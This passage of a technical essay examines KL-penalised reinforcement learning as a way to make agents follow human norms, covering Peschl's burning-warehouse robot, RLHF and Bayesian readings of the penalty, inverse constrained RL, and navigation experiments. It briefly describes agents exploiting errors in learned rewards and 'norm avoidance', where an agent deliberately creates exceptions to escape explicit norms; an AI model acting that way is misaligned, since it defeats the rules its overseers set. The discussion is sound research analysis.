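If the entropy weight α differs from λ, the objective still contains a KL penalty, but with a different strength and reference distribution. When α is smaller than λ, the new reference concentrates more on the best trajectories. In the three-path example with λ = 0.5, cutting α to a quarter of λ raises the probability of the rescue path from 71% to 98%. Without an entropy bonus, there is no KL penalty, and the robot takes the path with the highest combined reward.

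According to the thesis, an agent trained with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the two rewards has an objective of the KL form. This is exact only if the entropy weight, which is normally one, equals the norm weight.

The way an algorithm applies the entropy bonus also matters. Peschl trained the robot with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Wang and colleagues show that the usual entropy bonus in PPO rewards the randomness of the present action but doesn't credit that action with the randomness of later choices, whereas the trajectory divergence includes both. On the three-route map, an agent trained with the usual bonus would choose between the two roads out of A with equal probability, then do the same between the two branches at the fork. It would follow the three routes with probabilities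 of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so label bias would return. Peschl's formula avoids this by including −ln π in the reward at every step.

Wang and colleagues compared the two bonuses on three simulated robots, with five random seeds each. Counting later randomness raised the average score from 3,291.5 to 4,993.7 on Half-Cheetah and from 2,696.3 to 3,105.3 on Hopper, but made almost no difference on the four-legged robot. Scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 800 to 2,000, so this is weak evidence that the correct bonus improves performance. The argument that the identity requires the correct bonus doesn't depend on these results.

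The discounting in p_f must also match the discounting in the objective. In the 2021 abstract, Peschl multiplies f by γᵗ in the definition of p_f but not in the objective, so the two agree only if γ = 1. With γ = 0.99, a learned reward at the end of a 100-step episode would count for 37% of its value in the norm distribution but for its full value in training. Removing the discount from p_f makes the identity hold.

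If training discounts everything, including the entropy bonus, the trajectory form no longer applies, but the step-by-step form survives. The soft Bellman equations with a discount give

E_π[Σₜ γᵗ(f(sₜ,aₜ) − ln π(aₜ|sₜ))] = V₀ − E_π[Σₜ γᵗ KL(π(·|sₜ) || π*(·|sₜ))]

where π* and V₀ now come from the discounted equations. A departure from the norm policy at step 100 then costs about 37% as much as the same departure at the start.

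### The same objective in language-model training

Developers of language models commonly use this objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of texts, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the developers then train the language model to score well on that reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the objective of the last step as

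E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π||π₀)

where x is a whole text and π₀ is the model before this training, which serves as the reference policy. This is Peschl's objective with r in place of r₀, π₀ in place of p_f, and β = λ/(1−λ). The state is the text so far and an action adds the next piece, so the world is deterministic and the closed form applies:

π(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the text, or the few texts, with the highest score. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and cite studies in which it made a model's output less fluent and more repetitive. They argue that even a perfect reward wouldn't prevent it, because the average reward doesn't measure variety.

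The reward and the reference have opposite roles in the two applications. In Peschl's robot, the reference represents human norms and the reward represents a narrow task. In a language model, human preferences are represented by the reward, while the reference represents general skill with language, along with any offensive habits in the pretraining text. The success of KL penalties in language models is therefore evidence that the penalties preserve the reference's behaviour, but only indirect evidence that they can preserve norms.

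Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov et al., 2023) solves the closed form for the reward, so developers can train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the closed form as Bayes' theorem. The reference π₀ is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. They make the evidence a probability by defining a binary variable O with p(O = 1|x) = exp(r(x)) for rewards no greater than zero. Levine did much the same for single steps.

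In the three-path example at λ = 0.5, subtracting 2 from every task reward gives −2, −1 and 0, so the rescue, mixed and goal paths get a "yes" with probabilities of 0.135, 0.368 and 1. Out of 10,000 trajectories drawn from the norm distribution, about 8,756 take the rescue path, 1,185 the mixed path and 59 the goal path. About 1,185, 436 and 59 of these get a "yes". They make up 71%, 26% and 4% of the 1,680 trajectories that remain, the same shares as under the best policy. The robot therefore behaves as if it drew trajectories from the norm distribution and kept each one with a probability that rises with its task reward.

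The KL objective appears when someone approximates this posterior with a trainable policy. With β = 1, Jensen's inequality gives

ln p(O = 1) = ln Σ π₀(x) exp(r(x)) ≥ E_π[r(x)] − KL(π||π₀)

The gap between the two sides is the divergence of π from the posterior. The left side doesn't depend on π, so raising the right side brings π closer to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference.

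This view is useful in practice because it separates defining the target distribution from approximating it. If the robot ignores a worker, the target may give this behaviour a high probability (because f is wrong or λ is too low), or training may have failed to reach the target. The separation also allows other ways of approximating the target, such as drawing samples from the reference and rejecting some of them. Korbak and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They note that maximising the reward without a KL penalty causes collapse, while a method outside reinforcement learning, which minimises the KL divergence from the target with its arguments swapped, gets results comparable to KL-penalised training.

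They concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing β and doesn't yet explain a finding by Bai and colleagues that the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from π₀ during training. The closed form does give that relation for small departures from π₀. If σ² is the variance of the reward under π₀, a small k raises the average reward by about kσ² and the divergence to about k²σ²/2, so the gain is about σ√2 times the square root of the divergence. This applies to the best policy for each k, and doesn't explain why a half-trained model should stay near that curve.

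*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) derives the same posterior with a Lagrange multiplier, under the conditions that the rewards have an upper bound, β is positive, and the reference gives some probability to everything the policy does. Fan notes that practical algorithms, including PPO, only approximate the objective, so the trained policy may not reach the optimum.

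Fan also considers learning the posterior from samples drawn from the reference, each weighted by exp(r/β). In principle this works even when the posterior favours behaviour that is rare under the reference, but it may need very many samples. In the three-path example with λ = 0.1, the target gives the goal path a probability of more than 99%, but there is a 55% chance that 100 trajectories sampled from the norm distribution don't include it. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 language models, methods that used equally detailed reward signals made almost the same updates when the samples covered the target well, but different updates when the samples covered it poorly.

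*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri et al., 2026) applies the Bayesian reading to language-model agents that take several steps, such as shopping on a website. Because the underlying model can't be retrained, the method runs several copies of the agent in parallel, drops the less promising ones along the way, and duplicates the others. With enough copies, the remaining copies approximate the posterior over whole trajectories. On three benchmarks the method did better than prompting the model, and with enough computation it also did better than a standard reinforcement learning method that changes the model's parameters.

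Writing the posterior in this form treats the environment's transitions as part of the policy. This is harmless when each action has only one possible result. When results are random, the posterior also favours lucky results, as p_f does. Such selection is possible for a simulated purchase, which can be run many times and the unlucky attempts discarded, but not for a robot that dashes through smoke and gets only one attempt.

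## In what sense does the resulting policy respect norms?

Peschl presents the method as a way of ensuring that an agent meets constraints that are hard to express in a reward function. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The demonstrators keep the norms.
2. The norm distribution p_f therefore gives violations a low probability.
3. The KL penalty keeps the agent's behaviour close to p_f.
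4. So the agent keeps the norms.

Peschl explicitly assumes that the human demonstrators keep the norms. Whether p_f then gives violations a low probability depends partly on how many demonstrations there are. If people broke a norm in one episode out of five, ten demonstrations would still have an 11% chance of containing no violation. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million demonstrations without a violation. A tiny probability of violation under p_f therefore comes mostly from how the learned reward generalises. If that reward is wrong, it can make the wrong things improbable, and an agent can exploit its errors.

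The claim about the penalty is mathematically true, since the objective equals the task return minus a KL penalty for any f. But how close the agent stays to p_f depends on the norm weight λ and on how much task reward is at stake. The conclusion also relies on the unstated premise that an agent close to p_f rarely does what is rare under p_f. This can be proved too, but the result is weaker than it sounds.

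### How many violations a small divergence allows

Let p be the probability of a violation under p_f, and q its probability under the agent's policy. Sorting trajectories into two classes, violating and clean, can't increase the KL divergence between two distributions. So if KL(π||p_f) is at most K, then

q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln[(1−q)/(1−p)] ≤ K

The left side is at least q ln(1/p) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, and that entropy is at most ln 2. Rearranging gives a simpler bound:

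q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Suppose a violation has a probability of one in a million under p_f, and the agent's divergence from p_f is 2 nats. The simple bound on the agent's probability of violation is 2.693/13.816, or 19.5%, and solving the exact inequality gives about 18%. In a deterministic world, an agent can reach the 18% limit by following the violation-free trajectories of p_f in 82% of its episodes and the violating ones in the rest. It then breaks the norm in nearly one episode out of five and still counts as close to p_f.

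The bound is weak because the divergence depends on the logarithm of p, which turns a factor of a million into 13.8 nats. Guaranteeing a violation rate below 1% would require p to be about 10⁻⁸⁹ if K is 2 nats, or K to be below about 0.08 nats if p is one in a million.

### What the best policy allows

The agent that violates the norm 18% of the time satisfies the limit on divergence, but it may be far from the best policy for Peschl's objective. In a deterministic world, the best policy multiplies each trajectory's probability under p_f by exp(k R₀(τ)) and rescales, where k = (1−λ)/λ. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest possible total task reward. The violating trajectories gain at most a factor of exp(k R_max), and the rescaling divides by at least exp(k R_min), so

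q ≤ p exp(kΔ)

If kΔ = 5, a violation with probability one in a million under p_f has a probability of at most 0.00015 under the optimal policy, or about one episode in 6,700. The 18% agent can't be optimal here, because its violations add at most 0.18 × 5 = 0.9 nats of task reward and incur a penalty of 2 nats, so it would score higher by following p_f.

However, training only approximates the best policy. If an agent's score, k E_π[R₀] − KL(π||p_f), is 0.1 below the maximum, its divergence from the best policy is exactly 0.1. With that divergence, the exact form of the earlier inequality allows a violation rate of up to 2.4%, about 160 times the limit for the best policy. An engineer looking at a training curve would probably not notice a shortfall of 0.1.

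The stronger bound can also fail when actions have random outcomes, even if the trajectories of the soft-optimal norm policy π* replace p_f. A robot might take a forbidden short cut that nearly always earns a reward, find it blocked, and then break a second norm to earn the same reward another way. The task reward can multiply the probability of each choice by nearly exp(kΔ), so the probability of the whole sequence can exceed the bound. The weaker bound still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the agent chose its policy.

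### A price or a budget

Once kΔ reaches 13.8, the stronger bound no longer excludes anything for a one-in-a-million violation. If every violating trajectory earns x points more than every clean one, and task rewards are otherwise equal, the odds of a violation are p/(1−p) × exp(kx). The odds are even when kx = 13.8, which requires an advantage of 13.8 points of task reward at λ = 0.5 and 1.5 points at λ = 0.1, the weight in Peschl's reported example. Making the violation a thousand times rarer under p_f raises the required kx by only 6.9 nats, so "ensuring" is too strong a word for this arrangement.

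A designer could instead set a limit on the divergence, and maximise E_π[R₀] subject to KL(π||p_f) ≤ K. Attaching a multiplier β to the limit gives

E_π[R₀] − β [KL(π||p_f) − K]

The term βK is the same for every policy, so this is Peschl's objective again, with β = λ/(1−λ). Each norm weight λ corresponds to a budget. In the earlier example with rescue, mixed and goal paths, the policy uses 0.11 nats at λ = 0.5, 2.07 nats at λ = 0.25 and 3.46 nats at λ = 0.2.

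A budget has the advantage that multiplying the task reward by ten changes β but not the robot's behaviour. The same property is a weakness when little is at stake. With a budget of 2.07 nats, the robot ignores the workers and takes the goal path 42% of the time, whether that path is worth two points or two hundredths of a point. With β fixed, the robot would stay almost exactly at p_f for the smaller reward.

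Neither version forbids anything, because a finite learned reward leaves every possible violation with some probability under p_f.

### Learning bans from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers what demonstrators are not allowed to do, given the reward they are pursuing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes maximum entropy as one of the most extensively studied approaches to this problem in deterministic environments.

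Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known task reward R. They give each permitted trajectory a probability of exp(R(τ))/Z(C), where C is a set of bans and Z(C) sums exp(R(τ)) over the trajectories that C allows. Since R is fixed, only shrinking Z(C) can make the demonstrations more probable. The best ban is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstration.

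In the three-tile grid, suppose the reward is one point per step on the goal tile, and every demonstrator fetches the worker and then goes to the goal tile (LRR). Without bans, LRR has a probability of 6.3%. Forbidding the robot to stand on the goal tile while the worker is waiting removes every trajectory that starts by going right. Those trajectories hold 87% of the probability, so LRR rises to 48%. The inferred rule is sensible, but it also forbids visiting the goal tile first and then rescuing the worker (RLL), even though the demonstrations contain no evidence that anyone objects to that.

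Scobee and Sastry add bans one at a time and stop when the next one would barely improve the fit. On a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, every ban they inferred was genuine. The method missed a ban on one diagonal move, because an agent heading for the goal would hardly ever make that move anyway. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor and inferred bans from their paths, using a reward learned from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method detected the obstacle but missed some of its squares and added three spurious bans elsewhere.

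Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of candidate bans with a neural network that estimates whether each action in each state is permitted. This makes the method usable with continuous states and unknown dynamics. To train the agent, they maximise

E_π[R₀] + entropy − μ (E_π[C] − d)

where C is the cost of forbidden behaviour, d is a very small budget, and the multiplier μ rises for as long as the agent exceeds the budget. They can't set d to exactly zero, because the network never gives any action a cost of exactly zero and so no policy would qualify. In practice, their ban is a price that the algorithm keeps raising.

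Anwar and colleagues tested whether agents could learn rules missing from their reward. In one test, agents earned points for driving over dollar tiles on a track and could cheat by moving back and forth over the same tile. In others, simulated robots had to stay out of a region that was easy to reach. Their method performed as well as the expert, but so did a simpler method that adds the logarithm of a classifier's output to the task reward. The results differed when they transferred the learned constraints to a robot with two disabled legs and to a robot with a different body and task. Agents using constraints from Anwar's method matched the expert. Agents using constraints from the simpler method broke no rules but earned less reward than agents that ignored the rules, apparently because those constraints were too restrictive. The simpler method resembles Peschl's weighted sum but has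 no −ln π term, so the result suggests caution about reusing a learned norm reward in a new robot but doesn't test Peschl's method.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to random outcomes. Its algorithm raises the penalty on any feature that the agent accumulates more often than the demonstrators do. The policy is soft-optimal for the task reward minus these penalties, which is the same form as Peschl's best policy. However, Baert and colleagues fit the penalties with the task reward already in place, so no designer has to choose λ.

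As a grid world became more random, the method's violation rate rose only slightly, while methods based on the older, non-causal entropy did much worse. On simulated robots, at the entropy weight that gave the highest reward in most cases, the agents ended with no violations on three of the five robots, violations in 0.2% of time steps on the fourth, and violations in 11% on the fifth. In many tasks the agents still fell short of the experts, which were policies trained with the true constraints.

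Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop the assumption of a single known reward. Their algorithm sorts unlabelled demonstrations into groups with different preferences, fits a reward to each group, and infers the bans that all the groups share. On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred bans was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier likelihood method and 0.36 for the neural method of Anwar and colleagues. The grouping contributed little, since using two groups instead of one reduced the error only from 0.0267 to 0.0233, much less than the variation between runs. With two groups, about 13% of the squares that the algorithm banned were actually permitted, typically squares that no demonstrator had any reason to visit.

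Baert and colleagues argue that ordinary IRL is unsuitable for learning constraints because it can't tell whether demonstrators avoid a state because it is forbidden or merely because it is unrewarding. Peschl's robot has this problem, because its demonstrators neglected the goal tile. But constraint inference would handle the same demonstrations worse, because it assumes that people pursue the task reward wherever they are allowed to, and so it would conclude that the goal tile is off limits. Peschl counts it as an advantage that the demonstrations don't have to show the task, and methods that learn bans lose this advantage.

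### When a price suits a norm better

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, point out that some norms work like taboos, which must never be broken, while others are aspirations that people fulfil to different degrees, such as kindness towards children. A taboo is best treated as a constraint, which Scobee and Sastry consider a more natural way than a penalty to express the rule that a car must not hit pedestrians. A penalty that can be outweighed is better suited to aspirations and to norms that people rightly set aside when enough is at stake, such as keeping quiet in a building when it catches fire.

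A penalty also works better than a ban when demonstrations are imperfect. Scobee and Sastry's method can infer a ban only if every demonstration respects it. If 99 people in the small grid follow LRR and one follows RRR, the method cannot learn the ban on standing on the goal tile while the worker waits, whereas the one RRR demonstration would change a learned reward only a little.

Randomness also causes problems for bans. If a worker might step out of the smoke at any moment, a strict ban on collisions could stop the robot from moving at all. A limit on the collision rate is more workable. In the earlier smoke example, where half of all dashes end in a collision, a 1% limit would let the robot dash 2% of the time. Baert and colleagues had a similar problem in a highway simulation, where some cars began the episode already breaking the speed or distance limit, so even the expert couldn't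 avoid every violation.

### Common behaviour and required behaviour

Everything so far treats a norm as a pattern in what people do. Arnold and colleagues reject that starting point and argue that IRL is an inadequate basis for ethical behaviour because it copies whatever it observes. In their example, an agent can buy a trinket worth 60 dollars to it for 30 dollars, or steal it and risk a punishment equivalent to losing 100 dollars. Buying gains 30, and stealing gains 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. Stealing therefore gains more whenever that chance is below 30%, and an agent that learns from shoppers who act on these payoffs will learn to steal.

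If nine out of ten demonstrators steal, a KL penalty would be larger for paying than for stealing, because it depends on how rare a behaviour is and not on how harmful it is. An agent that always pays has a divergence of 2.30 nats from the demonstrators' behaviour, while an agent that always steals has a divergence of 0.11 nats.

Peschl's assumption that the demonstrations satisfy the norms answers the shoplifting case, because whoever decides which demonstrations qualify supplies the moral judgement that the statistics can't. But selecting good demonstrations doesn't separate the demonstrators' norms from their habits. Suppose 99% of good demonstrators stop for an injured worker because they should, and 99% start down the left-hand aisle because the door is on that side. An agent that never stops for the injured has a divergence from the demonstrators of at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and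 so does an agent that always starts down the right-hand aisle.

Arnold and colleagues add that an agent trained this way might learn what to do but not why. Two people may follow the same norm of helping someone in pain, one by calling a nurse and the other by holding the person's hand, and an observer who records only their actions can't see that the norm is the same. People also judge each other by their intentions, the reasons they give, and what they would have done in other circumstances, none of which a distribution over trajectories contains.

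Their most technical objection concerns norms that depend on the past. They describe a small world with a junction where the correct turn depends on where the agent came from. If the state records only the agent's present position, no reward on states and actions can produce the right behaviour. For any such reward, there is an optimal policy that always turns the same way at the junction, so it is wrong on half its visits, and choosing at random does no better.

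The usual fix is to add the relevant history to the state, as the small grid does by recording whether the worker is still waiting. Arnold and colleagues reply that IRL doesn't determine which history is morally relevant, so that judgement has to come from outside the method. Peschl says the method can adapt to constraints that unfold over time, which blocking single actions can't do, but this holds only if the designer has already put the right facts in the state.

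### Writing the norms down

Arnold and colleagues propose stating norms explicitly in logic, as conditional obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The agent then picks the highest-reward behaviour among those that best satisfy the norms. In a 3-by-3 grid with two goals, a rule against entering the corner that holds one goal makes the agent go to the other, even if the forbidden goal is nearer and has the higher reward. Such a rule applies in situations that nobody has demonstrated, and people can inspect it, argue about it and correct it.

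Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, connect rules of this kind to reinforcement learning. They write norms about abstract roles, such as a buyer who must pay with cash, and then specify which robot is the buyer and which object is the cash. Each norm defines the trajectories that fulfil it and those that violate it, regardless of how common the behaviour is among people. The learning algorithm turns this classification into rewards. The same norms can be reused for a different robot or shop by reassigning the roles.

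In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) finds that logical methods for making agents follow norms struggle in large, continuous and uncertain environments, while learning from penalties provides no guarantee about what the agent has learned. Alcaraz's system combines a reinforcement learning agent with advisers that argue about which norms apply, but people often have to write those norms and their exceptions by hand. Alcaraz also warns of "norm avoidance", in which an agent exploits loopholes in explicit norms, for example by deliberately creating an exception so that a norm no longer applies.

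The best defence of learned norms is that rules cover only what somebody has thought to write. Arnold and colleagues concede that hard-coding all of morality is intractable, and they want agents to learn explicit rules from observed behaviour and from instructions in ordinary language. Peschl's method is meant for unspoken norms, where a statistical tendency to behave like considerate people may be the best available option. When people can already state a prohibition, such as never leaving a worker in a fire to earn more task reward, this defence gives no reason to replace the rule with a penalty that enough reward could outweigh.

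## Does the method produce norm-following behaviour in experiments?

Peschl used the burning warehouse to test the full objective, which weighs a task reward against a reward inferred from demonstrations. A later method, MORAL, extends this objective to several groups of demonstrators. Related experiments test parts of the idea. Some penalise an agent for departing from human behaviour but copy that behaviour directly, without inferring a reward. Others infer a reward from how people move but have no separate task reward to weigh against it.

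### The burning warehouse

In Peschl's warehouse, the workers move at every step and an episode lasts 100 steps. In the ten human demonstrations, people mostly went after workers and neglected the goal tile. The policy and the AIRL classifier were both small neural networks that took the state of every tile as input.

Peschl trained the robot for a million steps, or 10,000 episodes, at each of several values of the norm weight λ, and measured how many people it saved and how long it spent on the goal tile. At λ = 0.1, the robot saved people and still spent time on the goal tile. The task reward doesn't depend on saving people, so apart from chance encounters, the robot must have learned this behaviour from the demonstrations. Ten demonstrations of at most 100 steps contain at most 1,000 actions, which is very little data for a neural network.

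The results are promising, but the test is weak. They come from a two-page student abstract about a toy world, and Peschl calls them preliminary. Peschl claims that the robot achieves its goal as well as any robot that respects the norms could, but doesn't calculate the best score such a robot could get. The error bars cover 100 episodes, so they show how much results vary between episodes, not whether a second training run would also succeed. This matters because Peschl's thesis later showed that learned rewards can vary a lot between runs on the same data. Peschl also doesn't compare the method with a simpler one, such as a KL penalty for departing from a policy copied from the same ten demonstrations.

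The warehouse is also an easy test of norm-following, because rescuing people interferes with waiting on the goal tile only by taking up time. A robot might save everyone in 40 steps and spend the other 60 on its task. The experiment doesn't include a norm about how to do the task, such as not shoving people on the way, which would apply throughout the episode.

A robot that splits its time like this is far from the norm distribution. Suppose the demonstrators, if they ever reached the goal tile, would choose the action that keeps them there only 5% of the time. Waiting for 60 steps then adds 60 × ln 20, or about 180 nats, to the robot's divergence. The earlier bound on violations relies on a small divergence, so it rules out almost nothing at 180 nats. Peschl measured rescues and time on the tile but not the divergence, so success on both measures isn't evidence that the robot stayed close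 to the demonstrators' behaviour.

The scale of the rewards also matters. Suppose fetching a worker means giving up five steps on the goal tile, and each step earns one point. At this weight, one point of task reward offsets nine nats, so the robot prefers the rescue only if the rescue's log-probability under the norm distribution is at least 45 nats higher than that of staying on the tile. Ten demonstrations can't establish odds of e⁴⁵ to one, so a gap that large would have to come from how the network extrapolates. If each step earns 0.1 points, as in the thesis, a gap of 4.5 nats is enough, which is odds of about 90 to one. The abstract doesn't give the reward per step.

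### Penalties for departing from copied behaviour

Boats on Dutch canals usually keep to the right, but their distance from the bank varies from place to place, and there are no marked lanes. Park, Cap and colleagues (2021), in *Social Trajectory Planning for Urban Autonomous Surface Vessels*, designed a planner for autonomous boats that minimises

travel time − Σₜ ln p(vₜ|xₜ)

where p(v|x) is the distribution of velocities that human-operated boats had at position x. The planner picks a single velocity at each position, so −ln p(v|x) is the KL divergence of its choice from the human distribution, apart from a constant. As in Peschl's objective, one term represents the task and the other is a penalty for unusual behaviour. But Park and colleagues estimated p directly by smoothing the recorded velocities, and did not infer a reward.

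The density estimate also included a uniform distribution at every position, so no permitted velocity had a probability of zero. Suppose 99 boats have passed a point and none had a velocity close to the planned one. The estimated density is then a hundredth of the uniform density, and the penalty is ln 100, or 4.6, higher than in water with no recorded traffic. In the experiments each time step carried a penalty of one point, so moving against the traffic was heavily penalised but not forbidden.

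The data were 667 boat tracks from three stretches of canal in Amsterdam, covering four hours of one August afternoon in 2017. Park and colleagues estimated p from four fifths of the tracks and tested the planner on the rest. Given a boat's start and destination, the planned route was on average 7.4 metres from the real one, significantly closer than the fastest route (p-value 0.018) or the route from a maximum entropy IRL planner (p-value 0.002).

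They then simulated about nine million encounters. On all three stretches, boats with the KL penalty met other boats head-on less often than boats using either alternative. The benefit was smaller when the other boats were human-operated. This is weaker evidence than nine million independent encounters would provide, because the simulations reused a limited set of routes and the human-operated boats followed recorded tracks, so they couldn't react.

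The IRL planner did surprisingly badly. Its routes were further from the human ones than the fastest routes were, and it met human-operated boats head-on more often on two of the three stretches. The likely cause is the choice of features, which Park and colleagues also emphasise. The reward used travel time, speed and three measures of closeness to the bank. None of these indicates whether the nearest bank is on the boat's left or right, so the reward could not directly encode "keep right". A neural reward like Peschl's avoids this limit if its input includes the direction of travel.

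Other researchers had meanwhile used penalties of this kind in games and driving, where an agent has to fit in with people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced piKL in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. piKL searches for good moves while penalising divergence from a policy trained to imitate human players. They tested it on the no-conversation version of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about shifting alliances. It predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy did and played much better.

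*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent trained with a method that builds on piKL. Two versions played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, and both had a higher average score than anyone else who played more than two games.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) applied the idea to simulated traffic in *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Their cars learned by driving among copies of themselves, with a small penalty for departing from a policy trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving. The cars reached their destinations 93% of the time, with a collision rate of 3% and an off-road rate of 3.5%.

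These results are good evidence that a KL penalty can preserve human conventions while an agent improves at its task. But unlike Peschl's demonstrators, the people in the data were doing the same task as the agent, so staying close to their behaviour usually helped. The reference policies copied from that data also performed well without an inferred reward, so the results don't show that inferring one is necessary.

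### Rewards learned from pedestrians

Research on robots that move among people tests whether the other half of the method, learning a reward, can capture unwritten conventions. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues fitted a maximum-entropy distribution to the joint trajectories of everyone in an encounter, since each person's path depends on the others'. One part of the model covers discrete choices, such as passing on the left or right, and another covers the exact paths.

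Kretzschmar and colleagues tested their model on two datasets. For the first, they recorded four people for an hour in a room of about 11 by 8 metres. The participants had to read and memorise newspaper articles posted around the room, which distracted them from how they were walking. The second contained 12 minutes of pedestrian movement at a hotel entrance. In cross-validation on both, the model predicted positions more accurately than three alternatives, including the social forces model, which treats people as particles that repel one another.

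Ten people also watched animated trajectories and judged whether each was human. They accepted as human 79% of the real human trajectories, 68% of those from the maximum-entropy model, 40% of those from an earlier version of the approach and 35% of those from the social forces model. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements. The test measures how human the movement looks, which overlaps with following norms but isn't the same thing, since people sometimes break norms.

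The model then steered a robotic wheelchair through an office with people in it. Sampling whole trajectories was too slow, so the wheelchair followed the most probable one and replanned up to five times a second. Following only the most probable path discards the variety in the distribution, which in the small grid meant never helping the worker. The model also assumes that people cooperate so that everyone can get where they are going comfortably. Kretzschmar and colleagues note that evacuations would need a different model.

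In *Socially Adaptive Path Planning in Human Environments Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Pineau also used a robotic wheelchair but learned its costs with Bayesian IRL instead of maximum entropy. Their model of the driver assigns probabilities action by action, which causes label bias. An expert drove the wheelchair among pedestrians, mostly in a lab, for 17 sessions of one to three minutes. The learned costs favoured a crowded spot that people were leaving over an empty spot that people were about to enter.

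Kim and Pineau compared the result with a human driver and with a standard planner that avoids obstacles on a short path to the goal. They ran each test ten times per method. The table shows the average closest distance to a pedestrian and average time to reach the goal.

| Test | Human driver | Standard planner | Learned costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person approaching | 1.64 m, 10.5 s | 1.16 m, 11.0 s | 1.62 m, 11.6 s |
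| One person crossing | 1.49 m, 11.6 s | 0.75 m, 13.2 s | 1.50 m, 11.6 s |
| Several people | 1.00 m, 9.5 s | 0.86 m, 12.1 s | 1.13 m, 8.6 s |
| Busy university hallway | 0.97 m, 41.3 s | 0.73 m, 45.3 s | 1.06 m, 49.4 s |

With the learned costs, the wheelchair kept almost the same distance as the human driver in the first two tests, although no training sessions took place in these conditions. In the hallway, a person sitting in the wheelchair could take over, and gave 68% of the commands with the standard planner and 18% with the learned costs. The standard planner's hallway results therefore mostly reflect the person's driving. The standard planner was also a weak baseline because, as Kim and Pineau acknowledge, it had succeeded mostly in static surroundings. They suggest that pedestrians would feel more comfortable with the learned behaviour, but they measured distances and times, not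 comfort.

The wheelchair follows the shortest path unless people are nearby, when it switches to the learned costs, which include the distance to the goal. It therefore doesn't weigh its task against a norm in the way Peschl's robot does. A separate hand-written rule can stop the wheelchair if an obstacle is too close.

The method in *Sample Efficient Social Navigation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baghi and Dudek, 2021) is closer to Peschl's algorithm. It uses maximum entropy IRL with a neural reward and a training objective adapted from AIRL. Baghi and Dudek trained it on 365 pedestrians recorded on a university campus and tested it on 784 others, from another campus recording and a quieter pavement. In each test, the simulated agent replaced one pedestrian while the rest followed their recorded paths.

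The agent entered other people's personal space less often than an agent trained on a hand-written reward, and less often than the real pedestrians did. Baghi and Dudek suggest that the pedestrians did so more often than the agent because real pedestrians often walk in groups, whereas the agent was always alone. If so, the agent learned to keep its distance but did not learn the convention that friends walk side by side. Keeping a distance is also easy to learn here, because the reward's inputs already included hand-designed measures of collision risk.

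The comparison with the hand-written reward is less informative than it looks. That reward penalised closeness only within 0.4 metres of a pedestrian, while the test counted intrusions out to 1.2 metres. Short of a collision, the penalty was also at most 0.004 points, compared with one point for reaching the goal. The agent trained on this reward never learned to avoid collisions. A designer who knew the test's threshold could have written a better reward.

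In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a convention that depends on timing. They simulated a robot and a person approaching a narrow doorway from opposite sides, collected 15 demonstrations, and created extra training data by varying the robot's starting position. The variations made the learned reward patchy, so the robot could get stuck at small peaks. Their method, Smooth Maximum Entropy Deep IRL, penalises large differences in reward between neighbouring positions.

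The experiment covered 13 new episodes, with five runs of each. A standard collision-avoidance method succeeded in the three episodes that needed no negotiation and got stuck facing the person in the other ten. Adding a hand-written rule, under which a stuck robot goes back to its starting point and waits, raised the success rate to about 82%. Maximum entropy IRL without smoothing also reached about 82%, and smoothing raised this to about 92%, a difference of only six or seven runs out of 65. The clearer advantage was speed. With the hand-written rule, the person took about 20 seconds longer to get through and the robot about 30 seconds longer, because the robot responded to the problem only after it was stuck.

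The robot learned to wait in a sensible place without a written rule for where that was. But the simulated person never gives way, so when the two meet at the door, the robot has to yield to reach its own goal. The experiment can't show whether the robot would still yield if pushing through were faster. The other pedestrian studies largely share this limitation. Their learned rewards cover both progress and politeness, and no study added a separate task reward large enough to make rudeness worthwhile.

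### Norms given as instructions

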